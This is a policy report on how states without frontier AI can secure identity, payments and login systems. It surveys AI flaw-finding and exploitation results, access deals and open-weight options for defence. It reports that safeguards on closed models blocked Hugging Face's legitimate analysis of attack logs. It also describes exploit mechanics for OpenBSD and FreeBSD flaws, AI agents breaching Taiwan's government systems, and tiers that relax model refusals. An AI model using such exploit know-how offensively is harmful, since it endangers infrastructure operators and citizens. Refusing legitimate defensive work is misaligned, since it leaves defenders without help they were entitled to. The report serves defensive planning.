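# Can middle powers secure national digital infrastructure without frontier AI of their own?

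## What has to be protected, and what AI changed in 2026

National digital infrastructure is the set of shared systems that a country's services depend on: its identity register, its instant-payments network, the login that citizens use for government websites, and the data centres that run all of these. Policy writers often use the related term digital public infrastructure, which Emrys Schoemaker describes as foundational systems for identity, payments and data exchange, built on open standards and open-source software so that a state can exercise real authority over them instead of handing it to foreign vendors. Many states run such systems for their whole populations, but very few have a company that builds the most capable AI models. Since April 2026, those models have been able to find and exploit software flaws at a scale that changes what it takes to defend these systems.

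A middle power, in this report, is a state with real technical and diplomatic capacity but no frontier AI developer, which in effect means any capable state other than the United States and China. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones appear. Most frontier models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's service, and the developer can monitor, limit or cut off their use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), after which anyone can download, run and modify the model and nobody can recall it. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Defensive AI means using either kind of model to find, confirm and repair flaws in one's own systems, and to detect and respond to attacks on them.

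### The layers of a national system

No single organisation controls an entire national digital system. Even where one agency runs the core, banks, ministries, software companies, cloud providers and phone owners own the rest, and each can repair only its own part.

| Layer | What it contains | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Central register or switch | The identity database, or the system that routes payments between banks | The operator, for its own code and settings; the supplier, for bought-in products |
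| Connected institutions | Banks, ministries, hospitals and others that send queries or payments to the centre | Each institution for itself; the operator can set conditions of entry or disconnect a member |
| Software suppliers | Operating systems, databases, encryption libraries, banking packages | The vendor, or the maintainers of an open-source project |
| Hosting | Data centres, servers, and the software that divides one server among many customers | The cloud company, or the state's own data-centre staff |
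| Citizens' devices | Phones, browsers, identity and payment apps | The maker of the phone, browser or app writes the repair; the owner has to install it |

The operator at the centre can therefore look for flaws in far more of the stack than it can fix. Indian institutions, for example, designed and govern the India Stack, the country's family of identity and payment systems, but Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia supply the cloud and AI capacity underneath, as Schoemaker notes. The core systems of the banks connected to it are slow and hard to change, so the banks have built layers of specialised software around them. MP-IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, an analysis from an Indian defence research institute, concludes that any flaw inside will take longer to fix as a result. A better flaw-finding model does nothing by itself about either problem. Open-source software reduces dependence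 on suppliers a little, since an operator with good engineers can write its own fix without waiting for the maintainers, but it must then maintain that fix in every later version.

### The life of a flaw

Before an unknown software flaw is made harmless, people have to find it, confirm it, disclose it, repair it and install the repair. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the American AI developer Anthropic, describes a flaw that had been present since 1998 in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data over TCP, the internet's basic delivery protocol, the receiver reports which stretches of data have arrived and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch fell within the expected range but did not check the start. By choosing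 a start far out of range, an attacker could make the arithmetic overflow, so that the system treated the same number as both below the gap and above everything already received. The system then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who could reach the machine over the network could crash it repeatedly this way.

Human reviewers had missed the flaw for 27 years. Anthropic's team found it by putting the program and its source code in an isolated container and giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, a one-paragraph instruction to look for a vulnerability. The harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and splits up its work) was simple. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then took separate files, read the code for possible flaws, and ran the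 program to test them. A thousand such runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. An attacker can search any open-source component of a national system in the same way. Where a state wrote the software itself and keeps the source code private, its own staff start with an advantage because they can read the code, although Mythos Preview could also reverse-engineer closed-source programs.

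A suspected flaw is of little use to a defender until someone shows that it is real. For errors in how a program handles memory, a standard testing tool can do this. For many other kinds, the most convincing proof is an exploit, an input that makes the flaw do actual harm. Defenders who write one are doing almost the same work as attackers, because an exploit that persuades a maintainer also provides much of what an attack needs. Carlini and colleagues had another copy of the model judge whether each report was real and important, then paid human specialists to check the serious ones before sending any out. The specialists gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports.

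The finder then tells the maintainer in private. A vendor that accepts the report reserves a number in CVE, the public catalogue of flaws, and publishes the entry later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a 2026 study, calls the days between reservation and publication the "disclosure gap" and assumes that the vendor knows of the flaw during that time but the public does not. A national operator that runs the software is part of the public. Secrecy protects it only as long as nobody else finds the same flaw, and a rival with an equally good model might.

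Repair means writing a fix, checking that it breaks nothing else and releasing it. AI models can draft fixes, but a maintainer still has to accept them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. The search had run for only several weeks and people had to check flaws before disclosing them, which partly explains the low figure, but it still shows that work piles up after discovery. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats the problem as a queue. If flaws come in faster than staff can fix them, the backlog grows, sorting urgent flaws from trivial ones gets worse, and known flaws stay open for longer. This result comes from a mathematical model, not measurements, but the mechanism is convincing.

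Operators then have to install the repair before attackers exploit the flaw, because a published repair shows where the flaw was. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits from only a CVE number and a pointer to the code change, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Installing repairs late was already dangerous before AI could do this. Microsoft had issued the repair for the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware two months before the attack, and according to MP-IDSA, the Indian machines it hit were running outdated software or had never received the patch. AI can help an operator find the machines that need an update and test it on copies, but someone still has to restart live systems such as the payments switch.

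Operators have much less time to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it, though the drop is probably smaller than the published figures suggest. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data in which the mean time from a flaw's publication to the first public exploit fell from 2.3 years, for flaws published in 2018, to about three hours for those published in the first half of 2026. The data cannot yet include 2026 flaws that attackers will first exploit next year, which pulls the latest figure down. A second dataset, drawn from the European Union's vulnerability database, has medians near 550 days for 2019–2021 and between 3 and 11 days for 2024–2026. It has the same bias, and much of the fall came before Mythos Preview existed. Even so, installing updates once a quarter is now too slow.

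### What the models of April 2026 could newly do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who could repair them), including some in every major operating system and web browser. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, describes GPT-5.5 as a general-purpose model for coding, research and office work, released with safeguards.

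The larger change was in exploitation. Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, it took complete control of ten fully patched programs; the older models had managed none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run code on a remote machine and had a working exploit by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they were most worried by the model's ability to join separate exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for any of this. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and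 autonomy, so other developers who make similar gains will probably see something like it.

These are a developer's figures about its own product, but a government laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had been measuring the same thing. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the tests could not measure its limit. Six tasks are not many,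 and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate is more robust, since leaving out any single model moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks that measure how far an attacker can get. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* describes one of them, "The Last Ones", as a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. An updated version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both ranges are small, have nobody defending them, and start the attacker inside the network. A payments switch with a competent monitoring team is a harder target, and AISI says its results do not show how the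 models would perform against one.

Sceptics still thought Anthropic had exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good and no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, assessed the two skills separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had looked at tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

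Epoch AI was less sure about the discovery of flaws. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and people who search harder find more flaws, whichever model they use. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for moving data across the internet, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

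This has mixed implications for a state without the best model. The best-established gains are in exploitation, which most directly helps attackers. Defenders first need to find flaws, and more money and effort seem to help with that even when the model is weaker. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, which was generally available, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. For defenders, the stronger model mainly offers better proof and ranking of flaws, so staff spend less time on each report, which is a real advantage when they are scarce.

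### The warning of June and the intrusion of July

The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 22 June 2026 the heads of their cyber security agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed industry expectations in both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked leaders to take five actions: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install updates faster, deal with software that suppliers no longer support, tighten control over who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for breaches, assuming some will happen. Reuters, in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026), called the statement light on detail and mostly a restatement of core advice. The agencies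 conceded that the actions were not new. They also urged organisations to use AI in defence, but none of the five actions requires a frontier model.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed on 13 August that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July, combining manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw (Blanchard and Satter, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). Alerts had gone out from 20 July. The ministry added that agents can make attacks faster and cheaper, and can use backup and testing systems to reach other systems (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026).

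Nearly all the detail comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that recovered 1,395 of the intruders' working files. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel for about four days, broke into 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* adds that the agents mapped the country's national single sign-on, the shared login for government services. The agents found developer interfaces left open to the internet, a service that accepted unsigned login tokens, a user database with no login, and passwords built from employee numbers, so they needed no zero-days. Weaknesses like these are generally in an operator's own code and settings, so the operator can fix them without waiting for a foreign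 supplier.

How autonomous the attack was and how far it got are less certain. Lagonsin says the intruders moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but Dream, quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, describes only scanning those organisations for weaknesses. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" but stressed the careful human work behind the set-up, and the ministry called it "hybrid". The ministry's statement supports the claims that the attack happened and that it used agents, but the counts of accounts and records rest on Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters.

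### The question, and five answers

The intruders in the Taiwan case used public tools to exploit ordinary mistakes. A middle power must also plan for a hostile state with a frontier model or a private stock of zero-days. No country, whatever AI it owns, can promise to keep such an opponent out forever. A sensible standard therefore allows for some breaches. The operator should find and repair serious flaws before attackers using current tools can exploit them. When it fails, it should contain the breach and restore identity checks and payments before the damage spreads through the economy.

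A state with no frontier AI developer under its jurisdiction may still have computers, source code, copies of open-weight models and a skilled workforce. It may also have a contract to use a foreign developer's frontier model, though Reuters reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Mythos models. The question is whether such a state can keep its identity, payments and login systems to that standard against attackers who may have the best models, even if a foreign government or company withdraws its help.

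A middle power has five main options. It can negotiate access to foreign frontier models on terms it can rely on. It can run open-weight models on computers it controls, accepting a weaker model in return for one that nobody else can switch off. It can pay for a national model, built or adapted domestically for its languages, systems and security needs. It can pool money, computing power, staff and bargaining strength with other states to get what none of them could get alone. Or it can put its institutions first, spending on faster patching, staff training, replacing old systems and practising recovery before it spends on better AI.

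## The case for negotiated access to foreign frontier models

The argument for negotiating access to a foreign company's frontier model is that defenders need tools about as good as the ones attackers will soon have, and that building such a model costs far more than buying access to one.

### Why import at all

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, expects hostile states and criminals to get near-frontier models by stealing them, bypassing their safeguards or using open ones. He argues that a country defending itself with weaker models accepts a security deficit. Leicht says nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence, but he thinks the two may stay so evenly matched that the defender's choice of model matters a lot. Simon Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, makes the same argument about European governments. A mediocre model does little harm when officials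 use it to write emails, but a small, lasting advantage adds up in a contest between rivals. Grimm asks readers to imagine securing a server with GPT-4o, a two-year-old OpenAI model, while an opponent probes it for weaknesses with Mythos.

That pairing exaggerates the gap. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, a commentary from an Australian defence think tank, puts Chinese open-weight models about six months behind American ones. A six-month lag still matters because, at the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task a model can complete more than doubles in that time.

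The cost argument is stronger. A frontier developer needs capital, energy, chips, skilled people and enough paying customers to fund the next model, and Leicht thinks every country except the United States and China is already outmatched on these. The most ambitious middle-power projects aim for the computing capacity that America had a year earlier. Grimm calculates that if three large European governments, each spending around $5 billion a year on information technology, together paid the French developer Mistral $3 billion a year, Mistral would earn about 6% of Anthropic's annual revenue. By comparison, a state has a large but limited amount of code to defend, and a hundred searches on the scale of Anthropic's OpenBSD search would cost at most $2 million, before paying the staff who check the results.

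Leicht has also co-written a report urging Washington to promote AI exports to its allies, and thinks the two sides' interests largely overlap. The Strategist is less confident that the United States will want to sell. It compares frontier models with advanced weapons, noting that the United States sells Australia the F-35 fighter but never offered it the F-22. Every developed country has some capacity for hacking, and a government with a hacking tool has a reason not to help rivals repair the flaws it could use. The Strategist therefore recommends that Australia work through its alliance with the United States, and build up its critical minerals and computing sites so that other countries need it in return. On this view, a state that waits until it urgently needs access will be in a weak position to bargain.

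### The kinds of agreement

States and companies have used or proposed six arrangements, which differ mainly in who can direct the model and who can stop them.

| Arrangement | What it lets a state or operator do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Partner programme | Chosen operators and suppliers run a restricted model on their own code | The developer picks the members |
| Vetted-user tiers | Organisations that pass checks get fewer refusals, and at some tiers a restricted model | Seat limits, monitoring, separate approval for each organisation |
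| Findings-only service | Operators receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs | They cannot steer the model or have it write an exploit |
| Government-to-government terms | Two governments settle who may have access and for what | Access depends on relations between them |
| Testing access | An AI security institute measures what a model can do | It gives warning, but repairs nothing |
| Hosting on home soil | The model runs in a data centre inside the country | The developer has to trust the site with its weights |

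Project Glasswing was the first large partner programme for a model of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the main ground for selection, which is that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion favours suppliers whose software is widely used over bodies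 such as the identity agency of a country of ten million.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards, so the main benefit of early access was a head start. Control over that access also gave Anthropic and OpenAI unusual power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

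By autumn Anthropic had replaced much of this with a standard application. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as updated on 6 October, has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws. It has no default limit on users, and approval should take two days. Red Team Access adds penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and writing exploits, for up to 75 people. A government team can apply if it names its leader, confirms that someone with authority over the target approves each test, and shows professional certificates or past work. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers the riskiest tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into this tier and reviews every application for it together with the US government. A payments operator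 can therefore get a Mythos model for ordinary defence through the standard application, but the most aggressive tests of its own switch require a review involving a foreign government.

OpenAI took a similar route earlier. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access and illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a widely used web library. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but refused to run it against a live server, which GPT-5.5-Cyber would do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Vetted defenders mostly gain permission to prove that a flaw is real, which ordinary safeguards hinder.

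On 11 May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to European businesses, governments, cyber security authorities and EU bodies (Quartz, 2026). George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, said such tools should reach "Europe's many defenders, not just the few". Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* judged that competition with Anthropic was as likely a motive as diplomacy. Buyers can use that rivalry in negotiations. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, got Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first Mythos announcement and three months after an agreement in principle. It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

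By late November OpenAI had renamed its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and given governments a separate application form. Blue reduces refusals on some models for everyday defence. The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation also has Red, and the strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI tells applicants that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

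Agreements between governments could cover all these programmes. Leicht wants states to sign framework agreements with the major developers, which would supply the government directly and set guarantees for every private contract signed under them. Leicht's closest example is the technology deal between Britain and the United States, which has stalled. The European Union is taking a looser approach. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises developers for often not disclosing how they choose who gets access, and promises a "Blueprint" by the end of the year with criteria for agencies, infrastructure operators and researchers. The Blueprint will be guidance that puts no new duties on developers, so its influence depends on their wanting European customers and goodwill.

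Access for testing serves a different purpose, because it lets an institute warn operators what attackers will soon be able to do. Britain's AISI could evaluate Mythos, while no EU government or company had access to it, as far as Tech Brew could establish in May. Grimm hopes such institutes can also arrange access for the rest of government, because they deal with developers regularly and employ people who understand the models. Germany announced its own institute on 8 June. Grimm says it will need good pay and quick hiring, which EU bodies have found difficult.

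Grimm also proposes the most protective arrangement, in which the models that the US government uses would also run on domestic clusters with no internet connection. The precedent is Trident, the nuclear missile system that Britain controls but relies on America to maintain. Updates might arrive a few weeks after each release, which Grimm prefers to having a model a year or more behind. A supplier could cut off a customer only by stopping updates, not by switching the model off remotely, so the customer would have months to adjust as the model aged. Grimm presents this as a sketch, and developers have reason to hesitate, because anyone who copied the weights from the site would have the model permanently.

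### India's search for access

India tried several of these routes at once. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that within ten days of the April announcement, the payments companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's parent One97 had asked Anthropic to let them test Mythos on their own systems. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) and a few banks also sought early access, according to Reuters, via Asia Insurance Post. The Paypers reports that NPCI wanted to look for zero-days in UPI, the country's instant-payments system. Central bank officials consulted the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England.

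In May the Indian government asked Anthropic to host its models inside the country, but Anthropic gave no assurance that it would. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reports that officials argued AI for banks, telecoms and critical infrastructure cannot run on foreign-hosted systems, because of national security and because foreign courts might have jurisdiction. The article also distinguishes local storage from local processing. OpenAI had let Indian customers store their data in the country since 2025, but its models still processed that data on servers abroad, so an operator who scanned source code under such an arrangement would still be sending it overseas.

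The company also told Indian officials that sharing Mythos was the US government's decision, as ThePrint's *Mythos risk prompts India to test for financial software flaws* (2026) reported on 27 May. India's foreign ministry led talks with Washington. It wanted a secure installation, preferably in India, and had already picked a facility and listed sectors and experts. The American ambassador said only that Washington was looking at some of the requests.

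India started testing without waiting for an answer. Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two of its largest software companies, examined their own products with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker Anthropic model that they could already use. Infosys focused on Finacle, its banking software, which financial firms use worldwide. CERT-In, the national cyber security agency, tested government logins and Aadhaar, the national identity system. The officials said the companies had used Opus 4.7 but did not say which model, if any, CERT-In used. They also gave no results, so outsiders cannot tell how much a stronger model would have added.

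On 3 June, the day after Anthropic widened Glasswing, officials confirmed that fewer than ten Indian organisations had been given access, from cyber security, telecoms, banking and finance. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) does not name them. The government had asked for CERT-In to have access, and officials said only that it might be among the public bodies to receive a preview. The big software companies were not included, and the government had said it would not lobby for private firms. A bank with Mythos might therefore find a flaw in Finacle, but Infosys, which would have to write the repair, did not have the model.

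Nine days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its newest models. Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that by July India's IT ministry was testing critical code with other companies' frontier models. Two months of diplomacy had produced a handful of places. The ministry needed no permission from Washington to test with the other companies' models beyond what any customer of a public model has.

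### What a sound contract would fix

Standard terms leave most of the risk with the customer. Leicht divides that risk into rising prices, reduced supply and complete loss of access, each of which needs a different remedy.

A contract for a named model can end while the system that the model protects is still in use. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its developer interface on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after launch, and approval for that model does not carry over to GPT-6 Cyber. A state should instead ask for a level of service, such as access to the best cyber model the developer offers to comparable American operators, within a fixed number of weeks of its release. It should also own the harness, so that its engineers can switch to another company's model without rebuilding their tools. Leicht recommends owning the harness as protection against price rises, and it also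 shortens the interruption if access is cut off.

An access agreement needs a separate clause on computing capacity, because a developer that runs short of chips may serve its own training runs or domestic customers first. Buyers cannot stockpile a model's work in advance, and demand will peak just after someone publishes a serious security flaw, when every operator wants to scan its systems at the same time. A state can pay for reserved capacity and spread its contracts over several companies and countries. Leicht concedes that a supplier can always claim a genuine shortage, so reserved capacity is more valuable if some of the machines are in the buyer's territory.

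The people told about a flaw should depend on whose code it is in. Only the operator and the national cyber agency need to know about flaws in code the operator wrote, but the maintainer of shared software also has to know about flaws in it so that they can be repaired. The contract should bar the AI developer from passing findings to anyone else and require it to tell the customer about any legal demand for them where the law allows. It also has to let a national agency use the model on behalf of other organisations. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers an organisation's own code and systems, and work for customers needs a second application, so an agency that scans code for ministries or banks would probably need both approvals. OpenAI lets users test other people's systems with explicit authorisation but forbids them to share their access.

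The main issue with sharing source code is what the developer keeps. Anthropic requires members of its programme to allow data retention, with human review of automated warnings, unless they have an exemption. It plans to let eligible customers store that data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI does not delete data immediately by default and handles requests for immediate deletion separately. Before uploading anything, a state should agree with the developer on retention terms and a ban on training models on its code.

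The published terms are weakest on notice. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A government could reasonably negotiate a warning period except in cases of serious misuse, time to finish open investigations, and the right to keep all reports and test results. But no company can promise to disobey its own government. The US government itself would have to promise in writing not to order a withdrawal, and a later administration could still reverse that promise. The Commission wants its Blueprint to set out what the EU would do if a developer or a foreign authority withdrew access. Leicht proposes a secure domestic site for the most sensitive uses and a weaker model, maintained by close allies, as a fallback.

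### What scanning reveals to the developer

An operator who scans a payments switch with a foreign model sends a foreign company the source code and gets back a list of ways to break in. The company could read both, as could a government with the power to compel it. Grimm reports that America's National Security Agency uses Mythos for cyberattacks, which makes this a realistic concern. It came up in ENISA's negotiations, which covered how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

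Refusing to scan software with a foreign model does not hide the software's flaws from anyone else. A hostile state with a comparable model can look for them in open-source components, phone apps and internet-facing systems. Scanning open-source or widely sold software reveals little to the model's developer except that the state uses it. The objection to sharing code with the developer is much stronger for private code, because the operator is handing over something an attacker would otherwise have to steal.

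Operators can limit what they hand over. They can scan a copy in an isolated container, leave out passwords, keys and citizens' data, and send components separately so that no single upload shows how the whole system fits together. However, scanning components separately can miss flaws that appear only where two of them meet. Fast repairs also help, because a list of flaws is mostly useless once the operator has fixed them. Banks whose core systems take longer to repair benefit less from this and need stricter terms.

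Findings-only services still require customers to send their code to a foreign developer. In August, Anthropic let business customers run scans with Mythos 5. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they would receive reports of flaws and suggested patches without using the model directly. This protects the model from misuse by customers, but Anthropic still receives their code.

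Developers want to monitor how people use a model that can break into computers, but a state wants nobody watching while it uses the model to examine its identity register. One compromise is for the customer to store the usage records. Running the model on a disconnected cluster inside the country would give the state the privacy it wants, if a developer ever agreed to that. Without such terms, an operator can still use the foreign model on shared software and a model it runs itself on its private code.

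## The case for running open-weight models at home

An operator that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it without anyone's permission. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the main attractions are that the operator's code stays on its own machines, its engineers can adapt the model to a particular task, it pays only for the computing, and the developer cannot change or retire the model. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of July 2026, adds that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, which is also the main argument for buying access to foreign frontier AI. Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

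An incident that month gave the argument some practical support. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines, so none of the attackers' data or the passwords in it left the company. According to SC Media, Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. Anthropic and OpenAI now run programmes for vetted users, which should reduce this problem, but an operator without approval may discover it during an attack.

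Adaptation is the least proven advantage. Operators could train a model further on their own code, past flaws in that code and the old programming languages their systems use. AISI did no special tuning before its tests and thinks the results therefore slightly understate what open models can do, but it did not measure by how much.

### AISLE's test of small models

Some of the best-known evidence that cheap models are good enough appeared in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws, extracted the faulty functions behind flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave them to smaller models, most of them open-weight. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, each model got a single prompt with some background on the function, often with a hint about what to consider, and had no tools to run the code.

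The first flaw was 17 years old and was in the file-sharing code of the FreeBSD operating system. A function there copied up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with 96 bytes left, so an attacker could overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory and take over the machine. All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged more than 200 times as much for Mythos Preview's input alone.

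The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because a model had to trace what happens when a number overflows. Only GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole chain of errors, and it proposed nearly the same repair as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reconstructed most of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

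A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the repair. AISLE ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and 12 of the 18 runs produced false alarms. Most of the false alarms were based on the claim that the length field could be negative, which its data type rules out. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but it had just three runs, and a model that raised false alarms half the time would still get all three right one time in eight.

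False alarms matter much more in a search of a whole codebase. Suppose ten of a system's 10,000 functions contain a flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags two-thirds of the others would give the staff about 6,700 reports to read. The real false-alarm rate should be lower, since a repaired function looks more like a faulty one than most functions do, but even 1% would leave the staff to find the ten real flaws among about a hundred false alarms.

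AISLE also told the models where to look, which is a large part of finding a flaw. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, reports that three flagship models and two open ones could not find two of the Mythos flaws without extremely revealing hints. The flagship models failed too, so the result shows how hard the search is but gives little evidence about open models in particular. Fort concedes that AISLE's results are an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in a fully automatic search, but replies that a good harness narrows the search before the model sees the code. That is plausible, but AISLE's experiment did not test that step.

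Open models have improved since then. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. This is a stronger result than explaining an isolated function because the attack worked on a large, heavily tested program.

### How a harness gets more out of a modest model

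The simplest thing a harness can do is run the model again. If one run has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, fifty independent runs have a 92% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). Ten million lines of code come to very roughly 100 million tokens, which GPT-OSS-20b could read once for about $11 and fifty times for about $550. But runs of the same model are not independent, because a model that gets numeric overflow wrong will probably miss overflow flaws every time.

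Using several different models helps with this, because they fail on different tasks. Besides the two operating-system flaws, AISLE tested models on a short Java exercise in which a user's input looks dangerous but never reaches the database. GPT-OSS-120b, the best model on the OpenBSD flaw, got the exercise wrong, while GPT-OSS-20b, which had done badly on OpenBSD, got it right. With both in the harness, a flaw goes undetected only if both miss it. But every extra run and every extra model brings more false alarms.

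The method is therefore workable only if suspected flaws can be confirmed automatically. The model tests each suspected flaw by running the program, as in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, and the harness drops the report if no crash or memory error follows. A weak model's mistakes then use up machine time rather than staff time.

Confirmation can miss real flaws in two ways. First, many flaws cause no crash, including most of those in the Taiwan intrusion, such as the service that accepted unsigned login tokens. To catch them in an identity register, engineers have to write their own tests, such as logging in as one fictional citizen and trying to read another's record. Second, a weaker model may find a real flaw but fail to write the input that proves it, and a strict harness will then discard the correct finding.

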